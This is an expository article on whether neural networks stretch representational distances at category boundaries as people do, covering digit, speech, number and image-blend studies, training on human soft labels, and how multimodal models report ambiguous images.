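Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained the cat–dog network ten times from different starting points, so the result doesn't depend on a single run. But they used only two loops, one of faces and one of whole bodies.

They also devised a "categoricality index", which needs no blends. At each layer, they measured the distance between the two test images in each of 1,000 same-category pairs and 1,000 different-category pairs. The index is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of distances. For example, if 90 per cent of same-category pairs have a distance of 0.3 or less, but only 20 per cent of different-category pairs do, the gap at 0.3 is 0.70. The index is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when a single cut-off separates them perfectly.

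They applied it to VGG16, an ImageNet classifier closely related to VGG19. Before training, the index was flat across the layers. After training, it stayed close to the untrained level in the first layers but rose towards the output. It also rose with depth in networks trained on digits.

A high index means images of the same category lie closer together than images of different categories. The index doesn't measure where the boundary between categories falls, so two networks can have the same index and still divide the blends differently.

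### Why noise favours stretching

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal use noise to explain why learning to classify stretches distances at category boundaries. In a brain, the same picture produces slightly different activity each time. Engineers add similar noise to artificial networks during training, often with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units. This noise matters most near the boundary, where a small change can reverse the label. If the representations there are further apart, the same amount of noise corresponds to a smaller change in the picture and is less likely to change the label.

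They express this with two quantities at each position x along a series. F_cat measures how quickly the category probabilities change with x. F_code measures how sensitive the layer's activity is to a small change in x, given the noise. In a large layer with weak noise, the information about the category that noise destroys is approximately

½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] p(x) dx

where p(x) describes how often stimuli at x occur. To keep this loss small, F_code has to be large where F_cat is large, which is near the boundary.

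For two categories, F_cat is the squared slope of the identification curve divided by P(1 − P), where P is the probability of the first category. On the earlier curve with c = 4, this gives 16 at the midpoint, 6.7 a quarter of the way along and 1.1 at an endpoint. In the theory, d′ for a small fixed step is proportional to √F_code, where d′ is psychologists' standard measure of how well someone tells two stimuli apart. If F_code is proportional to F_cat, then d′ is about 3.8 times as high at the midpoint as at an endpoint. Other constraints on the network give different ratios, but F_code still increases with F_cat.

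Suppose the correct probability of "cat" for a blend on this curve is 0.6. With F_code = 100, noise gives the network's estimate a standard deviation of about 0.19. If the noise is bell-shaped, the estimate falls below 0.5 about 30 per cent of the time, and the network wrongly answers "ship". Raising F_code to 400 halves the standard deviation and reduces the error rate to about 15 per cent.

This explains why stretching helps, but stretching can also occur in networks trained without noise. When Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained digit networks without dropout, the categoricality index still rose with depth, almost as steeply as with dropout.

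F_cat depends on how the categories are defined, not on how people perceive the stimuli. If someone trained a network to label strongly slanted digits "A" and all others "B", the theory would predict stretching at the angle where the label changes. It would also predict stretching at the boundary of a cat–dog classifier that relied on fur texture and put that boundary where few people would.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, refined both the theory and the measurement. In a small digit network, they computed F_code along a series from a 4 to a 9 and compared it with the cosine distances between neighbours. Apart from scale, the two curves were almost the same, so the cosine peak was probably not just a result of measuring angles, at least for that series.

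They also found that F_cat usually peaks to one side of the boundary, towards the category whose members vary more. The shift is typically small but can be large if one category varies far more than the other. A model's stretching may therefore peak slightly away from people's switching point even if people and the model switch at the same blend. It is safer to compare one peak with another, or one switching point with another.

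### A boundary that moves with the surrounding sounds

Speech provides a more specific test, because listeners' category boundaries move in a known direction depending on the preceding sound. English words can begin with "tr" and "sl" but not with "tl" or "sr". When Massaro and Cohen played people sounds between /l/ and /r/, the listeners tended to hear /r/ after a "t" and /l/ after an "s". In *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, de Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024) looked for the same shift in Wav2Vec2, a network trained on recorded English speech.

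They synthesised series of 11 steps, from "lih" at step 0 to "rih" at step 10, with "t", "s", "v" or nothing in front. At each layer, they averaged the network's representation over the duration of the changing sound and measured its cosine distances D_L and D_R from the two endpoints. Its similarity to /r/ is

1 − D_R / (D_R + D_L)

A sound at a distance of 0.1 from /r/ and 0.3 from /l/ has a similarity of 0.75 to /r/. When this value is above 0.5, the representation is closer to /r/ than to /l/. In a version of Wav2Vec2 trained to transcribe speech, the value in the last layer passed 0.5 at about step 5, where the output also switched from the letter L to R.

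The switch came at step 4 after a "t" and at step 6 after an "s", so the boundary shifted in the same direction as in Massaro and Cohen's listeners. The effect was absent in the first of the twelve Transformer layers, which combine information from across the recording, but it emerged around the fourth and remained until the output. It was weaker in a version trained only to predict hidden stretches of audio, without transcripts. An untrained network and one trained on non-speech sounds didn't show it clearly.

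De Heer Kloots and Zuidema morphed the series partly by hand, so step 5 after "t" and step 5 after "s" may not be acoustically identical. An acoustic difference would probably also have shown up in the first Transformer layer and the untrained network, so it is a poor explanation for the shift.

The comparison with people covers only the direction of the shift. No listeners heard these sounds, so we don't know whether people would also switch at steps 4 and 6. The researchers also compared only the network's probabilities for L and R, although another letter was most probable for a few of the ambiguous sounds. The similarity measure doesn't detect stretching either, because a layer that moved from /l/ to /r/ in even steps would still cross 0.5 in the middle.

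Even so, the shift is better evidence of a human-like boundary than a peak would be, because a peak is expected wherever a network's boundary lies, while this boundary moved as English listeners' boundaries do. The network presumably learned this from English speech, since "tr" and "sl" are common in its training data.

### From 9 to 10 in language models

Cacioli tested whether distances in language models stretch where numbers gain a digit. Whole numbers form an evenly spaced series with an exact boundary between 9 and 10, though they aren't blends. He put the numbers from 4 to 20 into sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed" and averaged each number's representation over four sentences. He then calculated the cosine distance between every pair of averaged representations.

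Representational similarity analysis correlates two such tables, one of which can contain the distances a hypothesis predicts. Cacioli's first hypothetical table contained the differences between the numbers' logarithms, because earlier work suggested that language models represent number on a roughly logarithmic scale. The second table contained the same differences, plus 1 whenever one number had a single digit and the other had two. With natural logarithms, the distance between 8 and 9 is 0.12 in both tables, while the distance between 9 and 10 is 0.11 in the first and 1.11 in the second.

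Cacioli tested six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards: two versions of Llama 3 and one model each from the Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families. In every layer chosen for the main analysis, the table with extra distance at the boundary correlated better with the models' distances than the table without it. The correlation improved by an average of only 0.02 to 0.09 for the boundary at 10, but by 0.16 to 0.48 for the one at 100. When Cacioli put the extra distance at 15, where no digit is added, the table without it correlated better in all six models.

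The neighbour distances are consistent with this. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average of the other steps, depending on the model. At 15, the ratio was close to 1.

When Cacioli asked the models to sort the numbers by digit count, only Gemma switched categories at 10. Qwen switched at 11 or 12, and the other instruction-tuned models had no usable boundary. The steepness of the identification curve was almost unrelated to the amount of stretching (correlation of −0.14), but six models are too few to rule out a relationship.

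Stretching may also have little influence on what a model answers. Cacioli pushed one Llama model's representations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers, then measured how much this changed the model's confidence in judging which of two numbers was larger. The change was 0.62 at layer 5 but only 0.02 at layer 16, even though the stretching was stronger in the later layers.

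Cacioli argues that the way numbers are written is enough to cause the stretching, even if a model hasn't learned the category. His main control was temperature. He assumes that the boundary between "hot" and "cold" is at about 22 °C, where the numbers on either side, "21" and "23", have the same format. In all six models, adding extra distance at that boundary made the hypothetical table fit worse.

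This control has weaknesses. As Cacioli acknowledges, "hot" is vague and depends on context. His temperatures also ran from −20 to 100, so some had a minus sign and one had three digits. If these differences in format add distance, they would have added it within "cold" and within "hot", which could have hidden a modest effect at the boundary between them.

The Llama models are a larger problem for his conclusion. A language model receives text as numbered chunks called tokens and doesn't see individual characters. Llama 3 has a single token each for "9" and "10", so its input doesn't show that "10" is longer. Yet at 100, Llama's instruction-tuned version improved by 0.32 when the boundary was added, more than Mistral, Gemma or Qwen, whose token counts do change there. Llama must have learned the difference from how numbers are used in its training text.

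Cacioli's experiment with invented words also points to some learning. A model given 17 nonsense words with no order showed no stretching, but a weak effect appeared (0.004 to 0.017) when the prompt listed their order. His results therefore don't separate the effect of input format from that of learning. Running the same numbers through untrained copies of the models would help separate them, because any stretching there would have to come from the format alone.

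### Do people stretch in the same place?

None of these measurements shows that people and a model share a boundary. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal aligned their curves to the classifier's own switching points, and the 9–10 boundary comes from decimal notation, which people and language models both use. ConvNeXt switched from duck to rabbit earlier than people did. If distances in its late layers stretched at that point, they would fit the theory well even though the model's boundary differs from the human one. Stretching is evidence that a model has categories, but researchers need human data on the same stimuli to tell whether the boundaries match.

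Psychologists already collect suitable data. *Perceptual discrimination difficulty and familiarity in the Uncanny Valley* reports an ABX task with faces morphed from a computer-generated avatar to a human. The researchers calculated d′ for pairs two steps apart, from steps 1 and 3 to steps 9 and 11. *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* found four studies that identified a category boundary in such series, three of which also found that discrimination peaked there. In an experiment described in *Is it the real deal?*, people called a face human 10 per cent of the time when it was 33 per cent human and 90 per cent when it was 66 per cent human. They were also more likely to call two faces different if the pair crossed the boundary.

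A researcher could give the same faces to a network and use representational similarity analysis to compare its distances with people's. Under the theory, cosine distance is proportional to the square of d′ for small steps. Squaring doesn't change the order of the values, so a rank correlation would be the same for d′ and its square.

A high correlation could still be misleading. Return to the invented cat–ship network, whose late layer stretches between 20 and 40 per cent ship, and suppose that people's perception stretches by the same amount between 40 and 60 per cent. If distances add up along the series, the six blends give 15 pairs. The rank correlations with people's distances are:

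| Distances compared with people's | All 15 pairs | Five neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Late layer, with its boundary in a different place | 0.85 | −0.25 |
| Early layer, with no boundary | 0.95 | undefined, because all five are equal |

Across all pairs, the late layer's distances are very similar to people's judgements, even though its boundary is in the wrong place. The early layer's distances are even more similar, although it has no boundary. Both scores are high mainly because blends far apart in the series are also far apart in every table. Comparing only neighbouring pairs reveals the disagreement, but there are just five of them, so a real experiment would need a finer series.

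A more direct method would build on Cacioli's hypothetical tables. One could move the extra distance along the series to find the position that best fits people's judgements and the position that best fits each layer of the model. The gap between people's position and a layer's would measure how far apart their boundaries are. As with switching points, the size of the gap would depend on how the series is spaced, but the order of the two boundaries would not.

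*Perceptual Scales Predicted by Fisher Information Metrics* (2023) comes close to this comparison. It measured how perceived difference grows along a series of stimuli, including interpolations between two textures, by having people compare the differences between them. It then related the results to a probabilistic model of perception using Fisher information, the quantity behind F_code. Running the same task on cat–dog morphs would provide human distances to compare with those Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal measured in their network.

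## Does training on human judgements bring a model closer to people?

If a model divides ambiguous images differently from people, researchers can try to correct it by training it on people's answers. Collins and colleagues did this with the blends in H-Mix to find out whether labels based on what people see work better in training than mixup's labels, which depend only on the pixel proportions.

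The researchers trained two classifiers, PreAct ResNet-18 and VGG-11, on 7,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and the 2,070 blends. Only the blends' labels differed between versions of the training set. They trained each classifier five times per version, with different random seeds, and averaged the results over both architectures.

They then compared the classifiers' probabilities with people's soft labels for 3,000 CIFAR-10H photographs. Their measure was cross-entropy:

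−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of people who chose category i and qᵢ is the classifier's probability for it. A lower value means a closer match. They also measured calibration error and the effect of an attack called FGSM, which changes every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Lower is better in every column, and the ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals across seeds.

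| Labels on the blends | Cross-entropy | Score under attack | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blends in training | 2.02 ± 0.12 | 13.12 ± 2.65 | 0.28 |
| Random | 2.11 ± 0.13 | 12.81 ± 2.84 | 0.24 |
| Uniform (0.1 for every category) | 2.16 ± 0.14 | 12.71 ± 2.79 | 0.25 |
| Mixup | 1.65 ± 0.11 | 10.62 ± 2.44 | 0.23 |
| Human proportions | 1.78 ± 0.12 | 11.69 ± 2.90 | 0.24 |
| Human proportions, softened by confidence | 1.48 ± 0.06 | 8.89 ± 1.59 | 0.19 |

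The proportions that people reported did slightly worse than mixup's labels, although the intervals overlap. Human labels softened according to people's confidence did best on all three measures. Their improvement over mixup is clear for calibration, borderline for cross-entropy and uncertain for the attack, where the intervals overlap widely. Keeping each participant's answer separate instead of averaging gave a cross-entropy of 1.44 ± 0.11, too close to 1.48 to count as a difference.

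Collins and colleagues didn't test the trained classifiers on new blends, so these results don't show whether the classifiers came to divide blends as people do.

### How far confidence softens a label

Under the softening rule, α = 50 × 0.0001^ω, people's average confidence of 0.63 for even blends gives an α of about 0.15. Adding this to each of the ten categories and rescaling turns a half-cat, half-ship label into 0.26 each for cat and ship and 0.06 for each of the other eight categories.

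The same calculation for the other mixing coefficients, assuming that people report the true proportions, gives:

| Proportions in the blend | Average confidence | α | Label for the two endpoints | Other eight categories together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.69 and 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.49 and 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.26 and 0.26 | 0.48 |

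Nearly half of the probability for a typical even blend therefore goes to categories that neither photograph belongs to. The participants didn't choose these categories. The rule gives "frog" and "airplane" the same share of a cat-ship blend, even if the picture looks more like one of them.

### Human information or just softer labels?

Softer labels might have helped even if they had contained no human information. A classifier that gives every category a probability of 0.1 has a cross-entropy of 2.30, only slightly worse than the score of 2.02 without blends. A classifier can score this badly and still classify most stimuli correctly if it gives very high probabilities to its wrong answers.

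Suppose people agree completely about every photograph and a classifier labels 75 per cent of them correctly. It gives the correct category a probability of 0.999 when it is right and 0.0003 when it is wrong, so its cross-entropy is 2.03. If training makes it less confident, so that these probabilities become 0.7 and 0.03, its cross-entropy falls to 1.14 even though it makes the same mistakes.

This could also explain why people's proportions did worse than mixup's. Mixup labels every even blend half and half, which gives the label an entropy of 0.69. The label for the even blend that people judged to be 0.99 bird has an entropy of 0.06. Any departure from 0.5 makes the label less soft, even if it comes from having only two or three judges.

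The uniform labels come closest to testing softness alone, and they didn't improve cross-entropy. But they also remove all information about the endpoints, so they can't show what milder softening would do. A comparison with mixup labels softened by the same amount as the human labels is missing. A program could produce these from the average α for each mixing coefficient in the table above, without asking anyone about a particular blend. If they also brought cross-entropy down to about 1.48, people's ratings of individual blends would have added nothing. Shuffling the ratings among blends with the same coefficient would also be a good test.

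The softened labels also had an advantage in tuning. Collins and colleagues chose the constants 50 and 0.0001 from 30 combinations using held-out, ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, but they don't report tuning the softness of mixup's labels in the same way.

An earlier experiment by Peterson and colleagues controlled for softness better. They trained eight networks on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, then fine-tuned them (continued the training) on CIFAR-10H, using 9,000 of its photographs at a time and testing on the remaining 1,000.

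One set of labels gave each photograph its own human soft label. Another gave every cat photograph the average human label for cats, and did the same for the other nine categories. These average labels show that people sometimes confuse cats with dogs, but not which cats look like dogs. The table gives the cross-entropy with people's labels for three of the networks:

| Labels used in fine-tuning | VGG | DenseNet | PyramidNet |
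|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Human, averaged over each category | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Human, for each photograph | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The labels for individual photographs did better than the category averages by 0.07 or 0.08. The average probability on each category is the same in both, so general softness can't explain the difference. People's answers about a particular photograph help a network predict how people will label other photographs.

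The benefit was less consistent when the researchers tested the networks on new photographs with ordinary one-hot labels. PyramidNet's cross-entropy, where lower is better, was 0.35 after training on individual human labels and 0.32 after training on category averages. For one version of ResNet, it was 0.49 with individual human labels and 0.45 with mixup's labels. Labels that make a network more like people don't necessarily make it better at predicting the official category.

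Human labels can still improve accuracy. When Peterson and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10H, human labels raised accuracy on other CIFAR-10 photographs from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent. On photographs less like the training set, such as zebras counted as horses, accuracy rose from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent. The comparison was with one-hot labels, so some or all of the gain could have come simply from using soft labels.

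The evidence that human labels protect networks against attacks is weaker. After an FGSM attack, five of the eight networks were more accurate when trained on human labels than on one-hot labels. Wide ResNet's accuracy rose from 24 to 35 per cent with human labels, but PyramidNet's fell from 22 to 19. A stronger attack, PGD, which changes the pixels repeatedly in small steps, reduced accuracy to 0 per cent for networks trained on one-hot labels and 1 per cent for those trained on human labels.

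The networks trained on human labels had a much lower cross-entropy under both attacks. They were less confident in their wrong answers, but under PGD they were still wrong almost every time. Judging by their size, the attack scores for H-Mix also seem to be cross-entropies, so they may reflect lower confidence more than fewer errors.

### Human labels for an unlimited number of blends

Mixup normally creates new blends throughout training, far more than people could label. Collins and colleagues therefore fitted an S-shaped curve to people's reports for each of the 45 category pairs. During training, the curve for birds and cats, for example, converts the mixing coefficient of any new bird-cat blend into an estimate of the proportion people would report.

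The classifiers trained with these curves had a cross-entropy of 1.16 ± 0.08, compared with 1.15 ± 0.08 for ordinary mixup, and both had a calibration error of 0.10. The scores under attack were 7.32 ± 2.27 with the curves and 7.46 ± 2.40 with mixup. Collins and colleagues conclude that the curves make classifiers more robust with negligible drawbacks. The difference of 0.14 is tiny next to intervals of more than ±2, so the results don't support that conclusion.

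The curves were unlikely to show what people's judgements can add, because each was based on only 46 blends and none used the confidence ratings, which had been decisive in the first experiment.

Ordinary mixup with fresh blends also had a much lower cross-entropy (1.15) than the softened human labels did on the fixed set of 2,070 blends (1.48). Making more blends seems to have helped more than improving the labels of a few.

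### Can becoming more human-like make a model worse?

Collins and colleagues offer another possible reason why people's proportions did worse than mixup's. They cite *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, in which Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths report that models whose similarity structure is very close to people's, or very far from it, learn new categories from a few examples better than models in between.

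Their theory imagines a teacher who describes a new object by answering questions such as "Is it closer to the dog than to the ship?" The student has its own distances between objects, and on a share ε of such questions these would give the opposite answer. The amount of useful information in each of the teacher's answers, in bits, is

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

C is 1 with perfect agreement. It falls to 0.53 when ε is 0.1, so a student would need about twice as many answers, and to 0.03 when ε is 0.4, so a student would need about 34 times as many. The answers are useless when ε is 0.5, but C is back at 0.53 when ε is 0.9, because a student who disagrees nearly every time can reverse the answers.

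Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 existing vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They measured each model's similarity to people by the correlation between its similarities and theirs. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that most ImageNet classifiers get wrong, the five models most similar to people classified 60 per cent correctly. The five least similar classified 31 per cent correctly, and the five closest to average similarity 10 per cent. Few-shot learning showed a similar pattern, and a model's squared distance from the average similarity accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in how well models learned from a single example.

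The theory doesn't fully explain these results. It puts the bottom of the U at 50 per cent agreement, the chance level, but the researchers measured each model's distance from the average model. Trained vision models probably agree with people more often than chance, and in that range the theory predicts that more agreement always helps.

The models that learned well despite being unlike people may also have something else in common. Every tested version of one family, BEiT, was very unlike people but good at few-shot learning. Related models aren't independent evidence, so a few such families could produce much of the left side of the U.

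The U-shape is a weak explanation for the H-Mix result, because Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared finished models and didn't train any on human judgements, and Collins and colleagues didn't measure how similar their classifiers' representations were to people's. A simpler explanation would be that the human labels were noisy and less soft than mixup's.

### Training on images from a network's own boundary

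A more direct test is to train a network on people's answers to ambiguous images and see whether it predicts their answers to new ones. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, did this with handwritten digits they generated near the boundaries of five classifiers. The classifiers ranged from logistic regression, which recognised 92.7 per cent of ordinary MNIST digits, to the network CORNet, which recognised 98.9 per cent.

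They generated the digits with a diffusion model, the same kind of program as Stable Diffusion, and steered each step of the noise removal in one of two ways. For half of the images, they steered towards equal probabilities for two digits, such as 3 and 7, from a single classifier. For the rest, they steered towards a confident 3 from one classifier and a confident 7 from another. To avoid meaningless scribbles, they had first asked people whether generated images were digits at all and trained another network to predict the answers.

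Four hundred people then named the digits in 500 images each. The researchers excluded 154 people who recognised fewer than 70 per cent of the ten ordinary digits mixed in. This left 246 people and 116,715 trials on 19,943 images, which form the variMNIST dataset. Each image has about six answers.

People disagreed noticeably about somewhat more than half of the images that the classifiers were unsure about, and nearly everyone gave the same answer for the rest. The results depended heavily on the pair of digits. Wei and colleagues counted an image as a success if at least 80 per cent of answers named one of the two intended digits and each of these got at least 10 per cent. More than 35 per cent of the images meant to lie between 4 and 9 succeeded, but fewer than 3 per cent of those meant to lie between 7 and 8 did.

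The images on which two classifiers disagreed also show that CORNet and VGG are more like people than the logistic regression is. People chose the digit that CORNet or VGG favoured nearly 60 per cent of the time, but the digit that the logistic regression favoured only about 20 per cent of the time.

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned each classifier on equal parts ordinary MNIST digits and variMNIST, and kept a fifth of the data for testing. The fine-tuned classifiers predicted people's answers to the ambiguous digits about 20 percentage points more accurately. All except the logistic regression recognised ordinary digits as well as before or slightly better.

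The models also became better at predicting which images people would disagree about. For VGG, the rank correlation between its entropy and people's rose from 0.08 to 0.74. Softer outputs alone would account for little of this increase. Raising a classifier's temperature increases its entropy for almost every image but leaves the images in much the same order, and a rank correlation depends only on the order.

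The experiment lacks a classifier fine-tuned on the same images with labels that don't come from people, such as half 3 and half 7. Some of the improvement may come from training on blended images rather than from the human judgements.

### Why the correlation started so low

Wei and colleagues chose the images partly by VGG's probabilities, which restricted how its entropy could vary. The 0.08 therefore doesn't show that there was originally almost no relation between which images were ambiguous for VGG and which were ambiguous for people.

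An image meant to be ambiguous for a single classifier was kept only if the classifier gave each of its top two digits a probability above 0.4, so its entropy for that image must lie between about 0.67 and 1.47. An image meant to make two classifiers disagree was kept only if each gave its top digit a probability above 0.9, which keeps the entropy of each below 0.55. VGG was the classifier for 2,000 images of the first kind and one of the two classifiers for 4,000 of the second.

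The researchers had therefore fixed whether VGG would be uncertain about 6,000 of the original 20,000 images before anyone saw them. They had also made VGG confident about the 4,000 images on which it disagreed with another classifier, even though people split between the intended digits more often on images made this way. Both facts push the correlation down. Similarly, exam marks predict little about students at a university that admits only top scorers, even if they predict a lot in the whole population.

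The small number of answers per image also weakens the correlation. If 80 per cent of all people would call an image a 3, there is a 26 per cent chance that six people will all call it a 3, which gives the image an entropy of zero, as if it were unambiguous. This noise affects the correlation both before and after fine-tuning, so 0.74 may understate how well VGG learned to predict human disagreement.

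The rise from 0.08 to 0.74 therefore probably exaggerates how much closer VGG came to people in general. The correlation of 0.74 is still good evidence that VGG learned which of these generated digits people find ambiguous. Testing whether this also holds for naturally ambiguous handwriting would require measuring the correlation on digits that were not selected using a classifier's probabilities.

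### Predicting individual people

Two people can disagree about an image because it is ambiguous and both are guessing, or because they draw the boundaries between categories differently. To look for individual boundaries, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the group classifier for each participant, using that person's answers mixed with the group's data and ordinary digits. This predicted each person's answers better by about 5 percentage points on average, with the largest improvement on the images that people disagreed about most.

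Prediction improved for 241 of the 246 participants and got slightly worse for the other five. With about 95 test images per person, a gain of 5 percentage points means roughly five more correct predictions. Chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent improvement, but the extra training on ambiguous digits could have improved predictions for everybody, regardless of whose answers were used. Fine-tuning on someone else's answers would test this.

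Wei and colleagues used each person's classifier to predict the other participants' answers, and found eight clusters of similar people. Classifiers predicted people in the same cluster better than people outside it, but some difference was bound to appear because the researchers had formed the clusters from these same predictions.

The researchers got better evidence from 18 new participants in the laboratory. Each judged about 500 images from variMNIST, and the researchers fine-tuned a classifier for each person. For each of 18 pairs of participants, they then generated about 180 new digits that the two people's classifiers labelled differently. If Anna's classifier labelled a digit 3 and Ben's labelled it 5, the researchers predicted that Anna would see a 3 and Ben a 5.

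The two people split between the two intended digits, in either order, about 3 percentage points more often than with the first set of images. When they split, their answers went in the predicted direction 12 points more often. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

This is a demanding test because the predictions came before the answers and concerned new images. It shows that the classifiers had learned something about how these particular people differ, but not very much. Two people who disagreed at random would match the predicted direction half the time. If the match rate for the first set of images was near that level, about 38 per cent of the disagreements over the new images still went against the prediction.

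### Photographs and faces

Wei and colleagues repeated the main experiment with generated pictures from nine broad ImageNet categories. People's answers most often split between bird and monkey, crab and insect, or frog and turtle. Fine-tuning on the group's answers improved predictions by about 4 percentage points, and fine-tuning on individuals' answers added about 2 more. The researchers say these results are consistent with those for digits, but the gain from the group's answers was a fifth as large as it was for digits.

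One reason may be that they changed less of the network. They added one layer to CLIP's image encoder to produce the category scores and trained only that layer. This brought CLIP's answers closer to people's without changing its internal representations or the distances between them, so its similarity structure stayed the same.

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, by four of the same researchers, used generated faces that lay between two emotions. Participants saw each face for 200 milliseconds and chose one of six emotions. After excluding participants who failed attention checks, the researchers had 22,450 answers from 66 people about 1,678 faces, or about 13 per face.

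For one network, DAN, fine-tuning on the group's answers raised the entropy correlation with people from 0.26 to 0.85. This correlation is higher than for digits, perhaps partly because each image had more answers. The researchers generated the faces with a different network, so they hadn't fixed DAN's entropy in advance as they had VGG's. But they discarded faces that weren't ambiguous enough, which could still have lowered the starting correlation.

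The gain in predicting people's answers varied greatly between networks:

| Network | Gain from the group's answers | Further gain from the individual's answers |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| DAN | 14 points | 3.5 points |
| ResEmoNet | 35 points | 1 point |

Part of ResEmoNet's 35-point gain may come from adapting to generated faces, which can look different from the photographs in its original training data. The researchers again trained only the layers they had added to CLIP, so CLIP's own representations didn't change.

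We don't know how far fine-tuning moved the internal distances in VGG and DAN, but measuring the distances between neighbouring images before and after would show this. Other projects have tried to change representations directly. According to Wei and colleagues, two projects from 2024, one led by Lukas Muttenthaler and the other by Shobhita Sundaram, brought vision models' representations closer to people's and improved the models' performance on a range of tasks.

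## Do multimodal language models resolve ambiguous images as people do?

Wei and colleagues' classifiers had to choose from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. A multimodal language model receives an image and a question, and answers in ordinary words. It could call a cat-ship blend a frog, a double exposure or a cat on a boat, so its answers can reveal mistakes that a two-way choice hides. But researchers have to decide which words count as "cat", how to phrase the question and what to treat as the model's confidence.

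### From words to an identification curve

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, a softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the program picks one. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) distinguishes three sources of confidence: these token probabilities, the agreement between repeated answers, and a confidence level in the model's written output.

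Each can produce an identification curve for a series from duck to rabbit. A researcher can begin the model's answer with "I see a", read off the probabilities of "duck" and "rabbit" as the next word, and divide the rabbit's by their sum. Alternatively, the researcher can ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask how sure the model is and plot "rabbit, 80 per cent" as 0.80 and "duck, 80 per cent" as 0.20. Here are invented results for one model:

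| Share of rabbit in the blend | Next-token probability | Repeated answers at temperature 0.5 | Most probable answer only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.95 |

All four curves cross 0.5 between the same two blends, but their steepness varies a lot. The switching point can move too, because a model's probability for one animal can be split across several words. If "duck" has a probability of 0.40 and "rabbit" and "bunny" have 0.30 each, sampling at temperature 1 will name a rabbit 60 per cent of the time, while always picking the most probable word will give "duck" every time.

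Token probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Suppose the reasoning favours the rabbit in six runs out of ten, and in those runs the model then gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.99. The token probability from one such run would suggest near-certainty, but repeated runs would show the ambiguity. Companies also don't always give outsiders access to token probabilities.

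For stated confidence, some researchers request a number along with the answer, and others ask for it afterwards. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) asks afterwards and drops replies without a number, such as "somewhat confident". With blends, this could remove the most ambiguous images. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a mixed method that begins the stated number with "0." and averages over the possible next digits d:

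c = Σ P(d) · (d/10 + 0.05)

If the model splits its probability evenly between 7 and 8, its confidence is 0.80.

Earlier studies disagree about which kind of confidence is best, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the ranking can change with how researchers compare them, even for identical answers. These studies compare confidence with correctness, but a half-duck, half-rabbit picture has no correct answer. For blends, the share of people who choose each animal would be a better standard.

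The wording of the question also matters. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) asked eight open models whether they could detect a pattern in images of faint noise. They fitted a curve to the share of "yes" answers at each contrast and defined the threshold as the contrast at which the curve reached 50 per cent. The same method would work for asking "Is this a rabbit?" about each image in a series of blends.

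They repeated the test with 25 wordings. The InternVL2.5 models' answers depended strongly on the wording, while LLaVA-1.5-7B's were more stable. Some of this variation is reasonable, because "Is there a noise on the image?" doesn't mean the same as "Is there a design on the image?" But a model can also favour "yes" or "no" whatever the picture shows. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models opposite questions, such as whether two lines were the same length and whether they were different. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to both 47 per cent of the time, so a curve based on its "yes" answers would mean little.

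### Turning a duck into a rabbit

The duck–rabbit drawing is a bistable image. The same lines form either a duck's beak or a rabbit's ears, and people usually see one animal at a time. Turning the drawing produces a graded series between the two readings, though it isn't a blend. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) used such series in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* to test five LLaVA models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. All five use the same kind of CLIP encoder, which converts patches of the image into lists of numbers that the language model processes alongside the words.

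Besides the famous drawing, the researchers used new pictures from an image generator. Each had to match the prompt "drawing of a duck head" one way up and "drawing of a rabbit head" after a quarter turn. Another model, GPT-5-nano, named the animal in each view five times. Of the 100 pictures, the researchers kept the 50 for which it gave the expected answer at least four times in each view.

The researchers asked the LLaVA models to list every animal in the image and began the answer with "I see a". They recorded the probabilities of the next token as they rotated the picture. The models had a clear switching point for 40 to 44 of the 50 new pictures, depending on the model. Four models from other families had one for 37 to 41 of them. When a picture showed a duck and a rabbit side by side, rotating it didn't reverse the answer.

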